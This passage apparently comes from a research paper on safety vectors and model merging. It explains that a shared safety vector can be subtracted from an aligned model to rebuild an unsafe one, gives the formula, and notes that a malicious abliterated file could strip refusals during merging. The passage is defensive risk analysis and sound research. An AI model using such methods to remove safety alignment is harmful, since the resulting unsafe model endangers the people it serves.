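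Deleting the unsafe copy afterwards doesn't remove the risk, because the safety vector contains the same information. Rearranging RESTA's definition of the vector gives

$$\theta_{\text{harm}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Anyone who has the safety vector can rebuild the unsafe model by subtracting it from the public aligned model. Publishing a fine-tuned model both before and after the repair also reveals the vector, up to its scaling coefficient. A team that plans to share a reusable safety vector should treat it with as much care as the unsafe model. This hardly matters for a small open model, since uncensored versions are easy to download, but it would matter for a company whose own model has no public uncensored version.

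Refusals are safer to keep, but collecting them as Hammoud and colleagues did can still produce harmful text, because the less aligned models in the pool also answer the prompts. OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers to about half of the BeaverTails prompts, so 1,000 similar prompts would yield around 500 harmful answers that someone would need to delete.

SubSafe-Merge avoids all of this by relying on a stranger's abliterated model. A bad file can do only limited damage, because SubSafe-Merge never runs the abliterated model or adds its weights to the merge. It only uses the difference to decide which parts of the experts' changes to remove. A faulty or malicious file could therefore leave refusals unprotected or strip out useful skills, but it couldn't insert new behaviour. Downloading a ready-made safety vector is riskier in this respect, because the user adds it directly to the model.
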